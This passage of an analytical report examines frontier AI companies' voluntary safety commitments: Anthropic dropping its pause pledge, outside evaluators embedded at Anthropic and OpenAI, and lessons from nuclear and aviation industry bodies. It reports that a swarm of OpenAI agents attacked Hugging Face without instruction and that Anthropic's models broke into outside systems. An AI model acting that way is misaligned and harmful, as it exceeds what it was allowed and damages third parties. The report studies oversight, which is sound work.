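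Twenty companies had signed the commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had still published nothing in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on devices.

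Eight of the twenty companies had still not kept an easily checked promise months after the deadline. Five of the six that published nothing are based outside the United States, where they may get less attention from the reporters and campaigners who follow American developers. If so, reputation may still explain why the best-known companies published.

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) says that twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. Fear of a US federal law probably did not motivate them, because the White House was by then turning away from AI safety rules. But the Seoul deadline fell that year, and California, New York and the EU were moving towards requiring such frameworks by law.

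A company can also publish a framework without promising much. Researchers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in older high-risk industries, and Anthropic's got 34 per cent. That score reflects how much the company promised on paper, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards before it could continue. The company called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable, but it removed that pledge on 24 February 2026.

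Even the first version of the pledge let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The second version went further and let the company do so if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, Anthropic promises mainly to keep its existing protections. Securing its models against theft by foreign governments is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promises to publish a list of non-binding safety goals, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

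Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, the political climate was against regulation, and one company could hardly achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

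Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, ranked the reasons differently. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year, and that the main reason was flaws in the old design. He said the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery.

How burdensome the promises were best explains which were kept and which were dropped. Anthropic kept the safeguards that it had managed to put in place "at reasonable costs". It dropped the promises that Karnofsky thought would require stopping development, perhaps for years, or something almost as drastic. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years, so it might soon have had to act on those promises.

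But Anthropic had promised more than it would have done anyway. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. The work needed help from busy people in many departments, and the policy gave them a reason to prioritise it. He had spent more than a year working on the policy, so he may overrate its effects. If he is right, the promise changed Anthropic's conduct more than a 33/50 letter changed the conduct of many members.

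Karnofsky also says that he and METR designed such policies in 2023 so that the prospect of embarrassment would make a company try hard to meet a standard it had publicly tied to safety. In February Anthropic accepted some embarrassment rather than the burden of meeting its standard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its word.

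Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher risk levels, so it could have limited the damage by defining them in a way that made compliance easy. It said it had rejected this option because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. A company that cared only about appearances would have been more tempted, although critics might have noticed. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for the company to admit this than to maintain a promise it wouldn't honour.

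The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul, unless the company sets its risk thresholds to match what it can do alone. A company that sets its own thresholds can defeat the purpose of the promise while still meeting its terms.

### A weaker threat, or a missing law?

The February change also seems to fit the threat explanation, since a promise lapsed after federal law became less likely, but a promise would lapse in the same way if the company wanted the law. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million to build, and the resulting delay loses the company another $400 million in sales unless rivals adopt the safeguard too. The company values keeping its promise at $100 million. It would break the promise if it had to act alone, because keeping it would cost $450 million. If a law bound every rival, keeping the promise would cost only $50 million, and the company would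 comply willingly.

Such a company could abandon its promise and campaign for a law in the same month without contradicting itself. A company that made the promise to prevent a law would also abandon it when the law became unlikely, but would have no reason to campaign for one.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic supported state bills that would require more transparency. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called for mandatory outside testing, with a government agency able to block dangerous models. This support for regulation fits the second explanation better than the first, but it doesn't show why Anthropic wants a law, which might reduce danger, handicap competitors or do both.

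### Outsiders inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called such access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

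Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had told them to. He wrote that every frontier company should act as though the attack had happened to it. Anthropic's own models had also broken into outside systems, though he called those incidents less severe.

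Less generous explanations are possible. Inviting evaluators in soon after such incidents is an obvious way to repair a reputation, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In response to a later essay by Amodei, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, suspected an attempt to shut out competitors, as critics of the White House accord did (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). But the essay's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, so it would burden a start-up like his only if it grew into a frontier developer.

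Preventing a law is the least convincing motive for Anthropic, because Amodei asked governments to make the access compulsory. That motive is more plausible for OpenAI, which gained less attention by matching a rival's promise than Anthropic did by making it first. But OpenAI also had reputational reasons to match it, because the Hugging Face attack had hurt its image and refusing would have looked bad.

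### What the companies had done by December

Both companies acted within about two months, on different terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced on 15 October | Agreements signed on 16 November |
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Broadly what its own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | What each assessment needs, including some unreleased models, source code and training data |
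| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the METR team also got company computers and office space. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom, and those at the lowest of its three levels, such as the biological-risk group SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

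These terms suggest that Anthropic wanted more than favourable press coverage. Few newspaper readers would have noticed if METR had also needed Anthropic's approval to publish, so Anthropic gave up that control either to satisfy a more expert audience or because it wanted the scrutiny. But it chose an evaluator it knew well. METR had helped to invent the kind of policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023 and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

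The team is also very small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that Anthropic's own comparison with bank supervision counted against it, because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and he called the arrangement a pilot. Another security specialist, John Strand, called it the best news he had seen all week (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

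OpenAI only partly kept Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the company's choice of evaluators but argues that access to whatever an assessment needs is less than Altman promised. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

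OpenAI presented these agreements as part of keeping the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls for an outside auditor, so OpenAI may have had to make a similar arrangement even without the pledge. It made the agreements after signing the accord but before officials and the companies settled on a December deadline for hiring auditors, so the timing doesn't show which promise it was trying to keep.

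In November, Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, although it had no standing promise to do so. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said it was meant to improve security and alignment. He also announced that the company had begun to wait fourteen days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop later ones, except for safety work. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay (La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he described the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

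Anthropic therefore slowed down while its competitors carried on, nine months after it withdrew its promise to pause. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The delay weakens the cynical interpretation of the February withdrawal, that Anthropic would never again give up a commercial advantage for safety. It doesn't contradict the company's argument about competition, because a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause that might last years. Also, the only evidence of when training would otherwise have begun is Anthropic's own statement.

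### How far the older evidence carries over

The most thorough research on environmental and workplace programmes asked whether firms join to be excused from routine inspections. Its findings hardly apply to American AI companies, because no agency routinely inspects their models. Companies that accept embedded evaluators are volunteering for more inspection. In the closest parallel from the older research, plants that applied to Performance Track worried much less about government scrutiny than other plants did. Likewise, the first AI company to invite evaluators in may be the one that expects them to find the least, or that minds least if they find something.

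Competition matters much more for AI promises than for plants' environmental commitments. A plant that cut its solvent use under 33/50 lost little if its rivals did nothing, and many Performance Track commitments also saved money. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Whether an AI company keeps a demanding promise may therefore depend less on its own motives than on whether its rivals make the same promise. The studies of plants help little here because they mostly treated each plant's decision as separate.

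There are so few companies that if Anthropic behaves differently from Meta, nobody can tell whether the cause is its motives, its customers, its products or the people who run it.

The older evidence is thinnest on employees as an audience, and they may matter much more in AI. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a public statement called Pacing the Frontier, including 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. They called on Washington to support international work on ways to pace AI development, but didn't ask any company to slow down (Fortune (2026)). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so this wasn't simply staff putting pressure on their bosses. When Altman made his pledge six weeks later, he said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks.

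Recruits may influence companies more than petitions do. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz objects that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may exaggerate how much its practices matter to them. An exaggeration could still change a competitor's behaviour if the competitor believed it. No researcher has checked Amodei's account with the other companies.

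### Reactors and airlines

Industry safety programmes can last without much help from public reputation. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power, where they believe industry bodies have been key to improving safety. They draw on both industries to argue that such bodies could also help manage the risks of frontier AI. Two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, which suggests they don't expect companies to manage these risks alone.

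American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, visit each plant and grade it. The institute shares the grades with the operators' chief executives but doesn't publish them. An executive whose plant does badly is embarrassed in front of the others, and the company may pay more for insurance. A government regulator that can shut a reactor down backs the institute.

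Airlines have a regulatory reason to take part in the reporting programmes they run jointly with the Federal Aviation Administration. When pilots report their mistakes through these programmes, the agency normally responds with training or advice instead of a penalty. Like EPA's Audit Policy, this offer is attractive because the regulator punishes mistakes it discovers by other means.

Frontier AI has only some of these supports. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical guidance, and its members scored well on the White House commitments, but they were also the largest developers and might have scored well without the forum. An American AI company that voluntarily discloses a failure gains little protection from punishment, partly because it has few rules to break. But an accident at one AI company can hurt all of them, as it can among nuclear operators and chemical makers, which may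 be why Amodei advised treating the Hugging Face attack as everyone's failure.

Simpson and colleagues chose two industries where voluntary bodies had worked, so their study can't show how often such bodies fail. In the early years of Responsible Care, member chemical companies reduced pollution more slowly than non-members, which suggests that a shared reputation may not be enough to make a voluntary body work. Nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI companies lack. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so they could explain faults to one another without losing customers. An AI company that explains how its models work may help a rival catch up, and Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture even from the METR team in its offices.
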